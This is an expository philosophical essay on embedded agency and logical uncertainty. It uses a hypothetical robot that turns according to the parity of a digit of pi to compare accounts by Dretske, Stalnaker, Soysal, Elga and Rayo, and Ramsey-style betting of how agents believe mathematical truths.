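# Belief and behaviour in embedded agents: how beliefs about mathematics relate to physical actions that depend on mathematical facts

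## An agent that is also a computation

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts in. People are embedded agents, and so is a robot whose processor sits in the same room as the boxes it moves. If such an agent runs a deterministic program, its behaviour can be described in two ways. Each movement is a physical event that happens at a particular time and place, and a loose wire could have prevented it. The movement also corresponds to the value of a mathematical function, because the program and its input determine the output just as the rules of arithmetic determine a sum. Asking how an agent's beliefs about mathematics relate to its physical actions means asking how these two descriptions are related. The problem belongs partly to decision theory, the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation, and it has no agreed solution in any of them.

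### Outside the environment and inside it

Most formal models of rational choice put the agent outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a character playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. He can also hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any deterministic game he knows which pixels follow from which presses. He can therefore choose well by comparing the possible inputs and taking the one with the best result, without having to think about himself, since he is not in the game.

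The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Every environment it considers is computable, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it.

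Emmy, unlike Alexei, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an agent like her: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Alexei has a function and can compare what it returns for each input, but Emmy has only an environment that contains her, and the action she is going to take is a fact about that environment. Since she will take only one action, it is hard to say what she is comparing when she weighs alternatives.

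### Why a limited agent is uncertain about mathematics

Emmy's size matters as much as her location. *Embedded World-Models*, a web essay by the same pair for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which cannot fit inside the agent's own head. The agent also lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. The laws of physics and the starting state of a universe might be short enough to write down, and an agent could know both for certain and still not know most of their consequences.

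This kind of uncertainty, about a claim that more computation could settle without any new observation, is called logical uncertainty. Logical omniscience is an idealisation that rules it out by assuming that an agent believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Suppose an observer knows which algorithm the computer runs but not what it will output. If the input came from a coin toss that the observer did not see, thinking will not reveal how the coin landed, and somebody has to look. If the computer is instead working out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, an observer who has not done the calculation could still find the answer by thinking alone.

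Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about a digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since anything implies a truth. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). So a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means completely sure. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the reasoner must give φ a probability of zero. Yet somebody who has not done the calculation should give φ a probability of about 10 per cent, because there are ten digits and no reason to favour one of them.

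The statistician L. J. Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, observed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who quotes this passage, rightly calls the problem "entirely general", because anyone who acts before drawing every conclusion from what they know is in the same position.

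### The parity machine

A small robot, similar to the computer with two wires, combines belief and behaviour. Its builders pick a position far out in the decimal expansion of pi. The robot's program computes the digit at that position and stores one bit representing "even" or "odd". The robot then turns left if the digit is even and right if it is odd. On one run in a hundred, a hardware fault somewhere between the first step of arithmetic and the wheels reverses the turn. A digit of pi suits the purpose because a finite calculation can determine it, but nobody knows a pattern that would let a person guess it.

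Four things in this set-up are easy to run together:

- the proposition that the digit is even. This is a mathematical or "platonic" proposition, meaning that its truth does not vary with physical circumstances. The label implies no view on whether numbers exist;
- the robot's internal state, here the stored bit, which supposedly represents that proposition;
- the program's output, understood as a mathematical fact about what the program returns;
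- the physical turn of the robot in the room.

The program's output is the least familiar of these. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) build a theory of choice on it. They argue that an agent should think of its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, not as a physical act. By logical necessity, the function returns the same output for a given input in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in all of them. They too decline to say what kind of object a computation is.

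When all goes well, the four items agree, so people don't ordinarily need to distinguish them when talking about machines. The table shows some ways the other three items can disagree with the fact about the digit, and with one another, when the digit is even.

| What happens | Stored bit | Program's output | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | "even" | even | left |
| A fault in the motor reverses the turn | "even" | even | right |
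| A stray particle flips the stored bit | "odd" | even | right |
| The program contains a bug | "odd" | odd | right |
| The program contains a bug and the motor also fails | "odd" | odd | left |
| The battery is flat | none | even | none |
| A toy car with locked wheels takes the robot's place | none | none | left |

If the stored bit counts as a belief, the robot with the motor fault has a true belief but makes the wrong turn. The toy car makes the correct turn without believing anything. With both the bug and the motor fault, the robot has a false belief but makes the correct turn, so we cannot infer beliefs directly from behaviour. The flat battery shows that the program's output, as a mathematical fact, does not depend on anyone running the program. Halfway through a normal run, too, the answer already follows from the program, but the robot does not yet have it.

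When a program has a bug, the hardware still does everything the program prescribes. "The digit is even" and "this program returns even" are different mathematical propositions, each necessarily true or necessarily false, and they agree only if the program is correct. A hardware fault instead makes what the machine physically does differ from the program's output. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, relies on this difference in a story about two ancient calculators set to multiply the same pair of numbers. The product is a single abstract fact, but the two physical readings have to be separate variables because one calculator might have a malfunctioning carry mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same allowance for a cosmic ray that strikes a calculator's circuits. None of this explains how to tell a faulty robot with a correct program from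 a sound robot with a buggy one, since that requires already knowing which program the physical machine is running.

The parity machine's unknown output concerns pi, but when an agent deliberates, the unknown output can be its own decision. Jessica Taylor's post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its own source code, takes one of two actions, and later simulates the code on the same observations. The simulation yields the action the robot took, even though the robot had the sense when it chose that it could have taken the other. On a view Taylor once held but has since moved away from, that sense reflects only what the robot had not yet worked out. A logically omniscient agent would have nothing left to work out. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should already know its own action.

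### What covariation leaves unexplained

What makes the parity machine's stored bit a belief that the digit is even, and what makes the turn depend on whether the digit is even?

The stored bit is a voltage, and the same voltage in another machine could record that a door is open, so its physical properties alone don't make it about pi. The bit has two features that Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, requires of beliefs. It can misrepresent how things stand, as when a stray particle flips it, and it helps to steer behaviour. But calling the flipped bit a misrepresentation assumes that it was already about the digit. An engineer would say that the robot turned left because the digit is even, but would not explain the toy car's left turn that way. The engineer seems to be right in both cases, even though pi does not physically move the wheels.

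For facts that could have been otherwise, covariation is a natural first answer to both questions. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature of the room, and depends on it, because the reading would have been different if the room had been colder. In Dretske's more precise version, a signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and the receiver's background knowledge k, but less than 1 given k alone, so the signal must rule out some possibility that k leaves open.

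If a digit of pi is even, it is even in every possible world, so the probability that it is even was 1 before the robot moved, whatever k contains. The second half of Dretske's condition therefore fails, and no signal can carry the information that it is even. Dretske restricts his account of knowledge to contingent states of affairs, so this is a limit of its scope rather than an error. An older measure of information, due to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, has the same consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), they identify the content of a sentence with the set of possible worlds where it is false, and measure that content as 1 minus the probability of the sentence. A logical truth is false in no world, so its content is the empty set and its measure is zero.

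Dropping the requirement that the signal rule something out makes matters worse, because covariation then becomes too easy to achieve. The digit is even in every possible world where the robot turns left, but also in every world where the robot turns right, or where the toy car or a pigeon turns left. The robot's 1 per cent error rate ought to matter, but it makes no difference.

The account could use the probabilities of a limited reasoner, but this would assume that the observer has beliefs about the digit, which is what needed explaining. It would also make the information depend on how much a particular observer has already computed. Such a reasoner would give the digit a 50 per cent chance of being even and revise that figure after watching the robot. People surely do learn from calculators this way, and Bar-Hillel and Carnap themselves allowed that a logical truth might be highly informative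 to some people in a psychological sense.

A more promising repair is to vary the position. If the builders run the same program at a thousand positions, the robot's turns should match the parities about 990 times, and the toy car's only about half the time. This difference is real, but it establishes a relation between the machine and a function, the one that takes each position to the parity of the digit there. The runs vary which digit the robot is asked about, while the parity of each digit stays fixed. A robot built for a single position has no such record of matches across positions.

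Philosophers who explain mental content by causes meet the same obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the problem of how a mental plus sign could stand in a causal relation to the addition function, which is an abstract object. Defenders of causal theories usually concede the point and offer their conditions as sufficient for meaning but not necessary. They leave representations of abstract objects to get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from their role among other representations. Robert Stalnaker's account of belief starts from behaviour instead, but it faces a version of the same difficulty because it takes the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, and "the digit is even" is true in every possible world.

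One conditional does seem to separate the robot from the toy car: if the digit had been odd, the robot would have turned right and the car would still have gone left. This is a counterlogical, a conditional about what would happen if a mathematical truth were false. The thermometer's conditional describes a colder room, which is possible, but no possible world has an odd digit at that position for the robot to respond to.

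## What it is to believe a mathematical truth if belief is a disposition to act

We can ask what the stored bit leads the robot to do, instead of what it covaries with. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous if it has had bad experiences with such caterpillars and now leaves them alone. The chicken has no word for poison, but avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, and if they are not, the chicken misses a meal. For Ramsey, that was enough to make the belief one about poison.

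Stalnaker built a general theory on this idea in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, people believe P if they are disposed to do what would tend to get them what they want in worlds where P and all their other beliefs are true. Somebody who wants dessert, and believes there is some in the fridge, goes to the fridge. Behaviour alone does not settle what people believe, because somebody who hates dessert and thinks the fridge contains none might make the same trip. Stalnaker therefore adds a causal condition. The person must be in a state that would carry the information that P under normal conditions, which means that, if conditions were normal, they would be in that state only if P were true. People can still have false beliefs when conditions are not normal. Unlike Dretske's condition, this one does not require the state to rule anything out.

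The account can apply to the parity machine only if the machine has something like a desire. Suppose its builders put a charging point on the left if the digit is even and on the right if it is odd, and the machine generally does whatever gets it charged. When it turns left, we would naturally credit it with believing that the charging point is on the left. But that belief isn't about pi, and the builders could have put the charging point anywhere.

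### Why everybody believes every theorem

Stalnaker takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Write W for the set of all possible worlds, and B for the set of worlds that might, for all an agent believes, be the actual one. The agent believes P just when P is true throughout B, that is, when B ⊆ P. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* (2022), shows how quickly this goes wrong:

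1. A mathematical truth is true in every possible world. So the proposition that the digit is even is W, and so is the proposition that 5,801 is prime. There is only one necessarily true proposition.
2. Whatever worlds B contains, B ⊆ W. So every agent believes W.
3. Every agent therefore believes every mathematical truth.

Stalnaker's two conditions lead to the same conclusion without mentioning B. Adding W to an agent's other beliefs rules out no worlds, so an agent who acts sensibly given those beliefs also acts sensibly given W. And since W is true in every world, every agent is in a state that it would be in only if W were true. A mathematical falsehood is true in no world, so no state could carry the information that it is true, and under these conditions nobody can believe it.

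Suppose the robot believes the builders' rule that the charging point is on the left if and only if the digit is even. The digit is even in every possible world, so the rule is true in exactly those worlds where the charging point is on the left. On this view, the rule and "the charging point is on the left" are therefore the same proposition, and a robot that believes the rule already believes that the charging point is on the left. Yet the robot may spend an hour at the junction doing arithmetic before it moves.

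People who make different mathematical mistakes behave differently, which is a problem for the view that there is only one necessary proposition. On that view, no behaviour could distinguish belief in one theorem from belief in another, or one mathematical mistake from another. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, recall an example of Hartry Field's in which two people hold necessarily false beliefs. One believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with a compass and straightedge, and gets out a compass. The other believes that a certain map needs more than four colours, and gets out coloured pencils.

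The problem also affects beliefs about contingent matters. Suppose that an agent believes P and that P entails Q, so Q is true in every world where P is true. If the agent would normally be in its present state only if P were true, then it would normally be in that state only if Q were true. Adding Q to P and the agent's other beliefs rules out no further worlds, so the actions that tend to satisfy the agent's desires in the worlds where those beliefs are true stay the same. Both conditions for belief therefore hold for Q, and the agent believes Q. This means that belief is closed under entailment. Philosophers call the result the problem of deduction, because it is hard to see what anyone gains by deducing a conclusion if they already believe everything that follows from their premises.

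The recent article *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts an argument of Daniel Greco's against trying to solve the problem by adding impossible worlds, including ones where the digit is odd, to the sets of possible worlds. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Suppose he is standing on Nassau Street, wants to reach the railroad, and is disposed to set off at right angles to the street. In an impossible world where all three beliefs are true, it is unclear whether he would reach the railroad. He would if the two lines are parallel, but he might not if they run in different directions, and in this world they do both. We need to answer this before Stalnaker's account can classify Lewis as believing that they are parallel, and nobody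 seems able to. The parity machine raises the same difficulty, since we would have to settle another counterlogical, namely what turning right would achieve in a world where the digit is odd.

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Logical omniscience* (2026) that the evidence against omniscience consists of things people say and do. They say "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", complain about their change when they have miscounted it, and make chess moves that lose at once. We don't observe them assigning a probability below 1 to a necessary truth, because "credence" is a theoretical term. When Schwarz overlooks a checkmate in two moves, he knows that his opponent can move the bishop to the relevant square, and he knows what would follow from each of his replies. Somebody could explain the whole sequence to him without telling him anything new. He has the information but has not put it into a form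 he can act on, and the same is true of the robot halfway through its run.

### Beliefs about sentences

Stalnaker's first repair changes what the belief is about. Ola, a character in Soysal's examples, seems not to know that 5,801 is prime. On this repair, she believes the necessary proposition W but lacks the information that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses W. That information is contingent, since the words could have meant something else, and it differs for each sentence. A person can therefore be ignorant of as many things as there are mathematical sentences, even though there is only one necessary truth.

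In some cases, what looks like ignorance of a fact is ignorance of what words mean. Schwarz gives the example of a man who walks about in a T-shirt, confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. People who have not calculated a remote digit of pi, however, need not be confused about any words, and many philosophers have complained that mathematical ignorance isn't ignorance of meaning. Field doubts that attitudes to sentences could explain why one person reaches for the compass and the other for the pencils. Soysal thinks the complaint can be answered if mathematical inquiry consists in finding out which sentences follow from axioms that fix the meanings of the words, though she does not argue for that view in the paper.

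A harder problem is that belief is still closed under entailment after the repair. Stalnaker raised this problem himself in 1984, and Soysal presents it as follows. Let ψ be a theorem that Ola has never proved.

1. Ola knows, of each axiom, that it expresses a truth.
2. She knows that if the axioms all express truths, so does every sentence derivable from them by the rules of inference.
3. ψ is derivable from the axioms. This is itself a mathematical fact, so it is true in every world, and Ola knows it for free.
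4. In every world compatible with what she knows, ψ therefore expresses a truth. By closure, she knows that it does.

Since ψ could be any theorem, Ola knows of every theorem that it expresses a truth. The third step holds even if Ola has no idea whether the sentence "ψ is derivable" is true, because closure depends only on which worlds her knowledge leaves open, and ψ is derivable in all of them.

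The closest thing the parity machine has to a sentence is the string in its memory that stands for "the digit at this position is even". On the metalinguistic view, its belief that the digit is even would be the belief that this string expresses a truth. Whether it does is contingent, because the builders could have given the string another meaning or loaded a different position, so the robot has something to find out. But suppose that before it starts computing, it has correct information about the position, the meaning of the string, and what its program does at each step. Together these entail that the string expresses a truth. By closure, the robot already believes this before the run begins, so the hour of arithmetic does not give it that belief.

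### Information that is present but out of reach

A telephone directory contains the same information as a reverse directory, which lists the entries by number. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, point out that the hackers of the early 1980s nevertheless wanted only the reverse directory, because it let them quickly look up who had a given number. Human memory is similar. In another of their examples, Jack can answer at once when asked which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, 23-H, but he struggles when asked who lives in 23-H. Whether we say that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives there or that he doesn't, we wrongly predict how he will respond to one of the two questions.

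Stalnaker and Lewis both proposed that a mind can contain several separate bodies of belief, or fragments, each guiding action in some situations and not in others. Deduction would then consist of putting fragments together. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo turn this proposal into a theory of rational choice. In their example, Professor Moriarty has given Dr Watson a difficult logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers it correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is written on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look at it, but standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the solution, so on that theory looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

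We could let Watson's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but then nothing would stop him from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo would like a rational agent to respect obvious entailments without having to respect all the others. They prove that no single assignment of degrees of belief can do this. Let q(A) be the agent's degree of belief in sentence A, and say that q respects the entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B). Take a long proof in which each sentence obviously entails the next. If q respects every step, then

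q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). The agent has to respect the entailment from the first line to the last, even if it took mathematicians centuries to find the lines between.

Elga and Rayo give the agent several probability functions, arranged in what they call an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation with the probability function that guides the agent's choices in it. Their example is a crossword puzzle with four blanks followed by the letters MT. One solver knows how to spell "dreamt" but writes nothing. Her probability that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in the row for situations where somebody has just mentioned the word, and low in the row for working on the puzzle unprompted. Their rule is that an agent in situation c should maximise expected utility according to the probability function for c. If the table has only one row, this is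 ordinary decision theory.

Logical competence then belongs to the table as a whole. In each situation the agent must be certain that "and", "or" and "not" work in the standard way for the sentences it is attending to, but not for every sentence in the language. This is possible because there are worlds where those words mean something else, so Elga and Rayo rely on the metalinguistic repair too. They show that this local requirement is weaker than full coherence, though it is still quite demanding. In an example they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player is considering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player assigns a probability of 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. To meet the requirement, the player must immediately assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", though many people would forgive a player who had not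 yet done the sum.

In this model, an agent thinks by attending to new sentences and updating every row on what becomes obvious. Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the sun and the wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. He attends to one part, learns how its truth depends on smaller parts, and moves on to the next. After enough steps, the sentence has probability zero in every row, and he declines the bet. Watson chooses what to think about next by the same rule as his other choices, so the theory can explain why it was worth stopping to think.

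Elga and Rayo hold that it is appropriate to ascribe a set of beliefs and desires to somebody when the behaviour it predicts is sufficiently similar to the behaviour that the access table predicts. They do not identify a belief with any one row, because if a high probability in some row were enough, the crossword solver would believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. They draw on Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), which describes a belief's "dispositional stereotype". For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes saying so when it is relevant, looking in the fridge when one wants a beer, and feeling surprised to find none. Similarly, the logician Gottlob Frege could falsely believe that every concept has an extension, meaning a set of the things it applies to, because he was disposed to assert it and to rely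 on it in proofs. He could believe this even though no row of his table gives any probability to worlds where it is true, since there are none. Elga and Rayo add that dispositions involving language do not make the belief a belief about language.

If the builders of the parity machine add a loudspeaker that can answer questions but forget to connect it to the stored bit, the machine's access table might look like this.

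| Situation | Information the robot can use |
|---|---|
| At the junction, after the run | the string for "even" expresses a truth |
| Somebody asks about the digit through the loudspeaker | none about the digit |
| At the junction, during the run | none about the digit |

Fragmentation gives a good description of the robot with the loudspeaker, which has an answer it can use for steering but not for talking. It has difficulty with the last row, because during the run the robot uses both its program and the position it was built to check in a single task. If the information in that row includes both, it already entails the answer.

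### Whether one fragment can hold the rules

Soysal makes the same objection using a human example. Ola wants to find out whether ψ is a theorem. She writes out all the axioms and rules, and explains that she is looking for a proof because a proof would show that ψ is true. She has one task and one context. It seems ad hoc to say that she must still hold one axiom in one fragment and the next axiom in another, since people don't forget the rules of chess while playing it.

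Bjerring and Tang generalise this into a result they call local omniscience. Suppose that, within a single fragment, an agent knows that each of a few premises expresses a truth, and also knows the rules of inference needed to derive some conclusion C from them. The premises then express truths in every world that the fragment leaves open. The first line of the derivation follows from the premises by a truth-preserving rule, so it also expresses a truth in all those worlds, and the same reasoning applies to every later line down to C. The agent therefore knows C in that fragment, however long the derivation is. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce conclusions that no ordinary person could see.

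Defenders of fragmentation could deny that people ever hold even a few premises and rules together, but a mind that fragmented would hardly be rational. If someone accepted that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, we could not predict that they would accept that Rome has many fountains. Defenders could instead distinguish between knowing a rule in general and recognising a particular case of it. Students who know the rule for "if" do sometimes fail to spot an instance. Bjerring and Tang reply that this usually happens because the student has not grasped the form of the sentences, whereas their agent understands every sentence involved.

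They think Elga and Rayo's theory fails for the same reason. Take an agent who knows that any two true sentences make a true conjunction, and who is attending to two sentences, S and T. The agent can infer "S and T", and applying the rule again gives "T and (S and T)". Elga and Rayo could say that the longer sentence isn't yet salient, but all its parts are, and so is the rule. If a row includes the rule in its general form, it includes everything the rule can generate.

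Elga and Rayo's theorem holds despite this objection, because the rows in their model need only contain facts about particular salient sentences. But the model seems unable to represent someone who has the general rule in mind and has not yet drawn all its consequences. Any first-year logic student is in this position, as is the parity machine, whose program is a general rule for extracting digits. Schwarz raises a related objection from psychology. He observes that people can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains the difference.

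Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek divide belief in another way, by making it relative to questions. A question, in these models, is a partition of the possible worlds into cells, with one cell for each complete answer. Relative to a question, an agent believes only propositions that answer it, meaning those that do not cut across any cell. This alone does not solve the problem with pi. "Is the digit even?" has only one possible answer, so its partition has a single cell containing every world, and "Is 5,801 prime?" has the same partition. To distinguish the two, the questions again have to be about sentences.

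Once they are, the approach handles Ola's case better than fragmentation does. Suppose her question is whether the axioms all express truths and the rules all preserve truth, and she believes that they do. ψ expresses a truth in every world in the cell where she is right. In the other cell, where some axiom is false or some rule fails, ψ expresses a truth in only some worlds. Because "ψ expresses a truth" holds in only part of that second cell, it does not answer her question, and she can keep all the axioms and rules in mind without having any view about ψ. Local omniscience does not follow, because truth throughout the open worlds is no longer enough for belief. Likewise, the parity machine could have a view about its program and its position without yet having one about whether the string for "even" expresses a truth. The partitions do not explain why an hour of computing should give it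 that view.

### Belief as the ability to compute an answer

Soysal's proposal brings the computing in. She starts from the algorithmic model of knowledge that Joseph Halpern and colleagues developed in the 1990s, in which an agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?". An agent knows a sentence if the algorithm returns "yes". Nothing guarantees that an algorithm which returns "yes" for some axioms will do so for a theorem that follows from them, so closure never gets started. Soysal combines this with Stalnaker's causal condition. In her first version, an agent S knows that a sentence φ expresses a truth if and only if:

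- S is in a state that carries the information that φ expresses a truth; and
- S has an algorithm that reliably outputs "true" if somebody asks S whether φ is true, using at most resources R.

R covers the agent's time, attention, energy and other resources. For belief, S need only be in a state that would carry the information under normal conditions, and the algorithm need not be reliable. Two people can also know the same thing in different ways. Ola works out that 197 × 49 = 9,653 in her head, while Pars has memorised it along with some other products, so they differ in what other questions they can answer.

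Answering "true" is a narrow sort of behaviour, so in a later version Soysal replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the agent's desires in tasks related to φ. Without the restriction to related tasks, the old argument for closure would succeed again. Soysal also has an independent reason for the restriction. On Stalnaker's account, to believe P is to act suitably for worlds where P and all one's other beliefs are true, so every belief a person holds has the same role in producing behaviour. The belief that there is dessert in the fridge would dispose them to do exactly what the belief that somebody was elected President does. Tying each belief to its own range of tasks avoids this absurd result.

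On this view, an agent can know a conjunction without knowing one of its conjuncts. If the axioms entail the theorem, then "the axioms are true" and "the axioms and the theorem are true" pick out the same set of worlds, and so express the same proposition. Ola knows that proposition through her ability to list and use the axioms, but she doesn't know the theorem. Soysal accepts this and concludes that sentences of the form "Ola knows that A and B" must work in a more complicated way than they appear to. That consequence seems tolerable, though she also leaves open how to decide which tasks go with which belief outside mathematics.

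On Soysal's account, whether the parity machine knows that the digit is even depends on R. The robot can know this before it has run its program, because Soysal treats knowledge as an ability and, after considering it, rejects the requirement of a finished calculation. If the run takes an hour and R allows two, the robot already knows. If R allows only one second, it does not know until the bit is in memory, where it can look the answer up. That seems right about people too. We say that somebody knows what 12 × 13 is if they can work it out in a moment, but not if they would need a month.

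The toy car with locked wheels is a more awkward case, because its left turn can count as the output of a very simple algorithm that gives the same answer to every question. The car fails the reliability requirement for knowledge, since Soysal measures reliability over a class of similar sentences and the car does no better than chance across them. Belief has no reliability requirement, so only the causal condition can exclude the car. Whether the robot with the bug, which stores "odd", falsely believes that the digit is odd also depends on the causal condition. The robot does believe this if "normal conditions" means running the program the builders intended. If the buggy program is the normal one, the robot would store "odd" at this position under normal conditions even though the digit is even, so its state would not carry the information that a false belief requires. We can't choose between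 these readings without knowing which function the robot is supposed to compute, and Saul Kripke's rule-following problem suggests that its behaviour so far may not be enough to settle this.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contains a similar proposal that gives up fragments. It begins with a machine invented by Stalnaker, in which component A registers whether one whole number is odd or even and component B does the same for another. Together, their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but no output of the machine depends on the sum's parity. If a third component is added to compare the outputs of A and B, the machine can respond to the parity of the sum. In the article's terms, a system has access to some information, for the purpose of a given behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. The enlarged machine gains access to the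 parity of the sum but loses access to the parity of each number, because its final output is the same for two even numbers as for two odd ones. Since no situation would make the machine's behaviour depend on the lost information, it makes no sense to say that the machine keeps it in another fragment.

The article answers Bjerring and Tang with a second imaginary machine, which tries to transform one formula into another by a rule of inference within a time limit. It may get from the first formula to the second, and from the second to the third, yet run out of time between the first and the third. It can therefore apply the rule in general without reaching all its consequences. No coherent probability function guides its behaviour, so it need not follow the whole chain. This is a convincing account of how competence is possible without omniscience, but so far it covers only machines that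 behave as their inventor stipulates. The article offers no sufficient condition for belief, and explaining human failures would require evidence about how people process representations.

It also states clearly what such a system's behaviour depends on. When the machine receives 1571 and 1591, its output can carry the information that the sum of the current inputs is even, because the inputs could have been 1572 and 1591, whose sum is odd. The output can't carry the information that 1571 + 1591 is even, because that is true in every world. This kind of dependence doesn't require language. Rayo describes a farmer who regularly buys fencing for square fields of different sizes and stops loading the cart when it holds four times what one side needs. The farmer may be unable to state the theorem about perimeters, but the amount of fencing in the cart depends on the right relation between two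 quantities.

The parity machine's belief that the digit is even would then consist in its readiness to steer, answer and calculate in ways that depend on whether the position stored in its memory has an even digit. These actions depend on a contingent fact about its memory, and that fact concerns pi only because the memory's contents stand for a position in pi. Soysal's condition likewise starts from sentences that already have meanings. Both proposals explain how a robot with the right program and input can still lack the answer, but neither explains what makes it an answer about pi.

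They also treat belief as something an agent either has or lacks. Somebody who has not calculated the digit has no algorithm that outputs "even" or "odd" within the next second, but would still take a bet on "even" at two to one and refuse it at one to two. Ramsey used bets to measure how strongly people believe things, as well as what they believe.

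## Prices and bets as beliefs about mathematical sentences

A ticket pays $1 if the sentence "the digit at this position is even" is true, and nothing if it is false. Someone who has not worked out the digit might buy the ticket at any price up to 50 cents and sell it at any price above that. According to a tradition that begins with Ramsey and de Finetti, this person believes the sentence to degree 50 per cent. A price is still a disposition to act, but it comes in degrees, and people can have one before they know how to calculate the answer.

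Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, argues that an agent's choices, including its choice of what to say, reveal its beliefs. People's words and other choices usually agree. But somebody who hates getting wet may say that it is raining and still leave the umbrella at home, and then we have to judge whether they are irrational, lying or unsure of the language. Parikh also denies that belief states are propositions, since a person can agree that Hesperus is bright this evening and deny that Phosphorus is, although both are names for Venus. Prices can differ in the same way. For Stalnaker, "the digit is even" and "5,801 is prime" express the same necessary proposition, but someone can still price one at 50 cents and the other at 90.

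### Why the Dutch book argument demands omniscience

Parikh gives the example of Carol, who assigns probabilities of 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y". A bookmaker can buy tickets on X and Y from her for 60 cents in total and sell her a ticket on "X or Y" for 80 cents, where each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. If X or Y happens, he owes her $1 and she owes him at least $1. If neither happens, nobody owes anything. Carol therefore loses at least 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss at the bettor's own prices is called a Dutch book. The standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is vulnerable to one.

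Parikh stresses that Carol's prices are unwise but not impossible, since she can make these bets. The betting account therefore lets people believe a mathematical falsehood, by overpaying for a bet on it. This is an advantage over Stalnaker's account, on which nobody can believe one.

For mathematical sentences, however, the argument proves too much. Suppose that the digit is in fact even, and that a bettor prices "even" and "odd" at 50 cents each. The prices add up to $1, and for a coin toss they would be beyond criticism. A bookmaker who has computed the digit makes two bets:

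- he buys an "even" ticket from the bettor for 50 cents;
- he sells the bettor an "odd" ticket for 50 cents.

The payments cancel, the bookmaker collects $1, and the bettor holds a worthless ticket. The digit is even in every possible world, so the bettor loses $1 in every possible world, which makes this a Dutch book. If the prices are x for "even" and y for "odd", the loss is 1 − x + y, which is zero only when x = 1 and y = 0. The same reasoning applies to every mathematical sentence, so a bettor can avoid all Dutch books only by being logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't know.

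Someone who had peeked at a coin could take $1 from the bettor just as easily, and we would not call the bettor irrational for losing it. The two cases differ under the argument only because the coin could have landed the other way.

### Reading missed implications from prices

An observer can still learn something from prices that break the laws of probability. If A implies B, a ticket on B pays whenever a ticket on A does, so a bettor who would rather hold the ticket on A has missed the implication. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, use this to measure how well people reason. One of their examples is a person who would rather bet that some water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling.

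Their model starts from statements in a language instead of a ready-made set of possible worlds. They assume that an observer can find out the probability π(φ) that the agent gives to each statement φ. They then look for a set of states Ω, a function t that maps each statement to the states where the agent takes it to be true, and a function λ that gives each set of states a likelihood, such that

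λ(t(φ)) = π(φ) for every statement φ.

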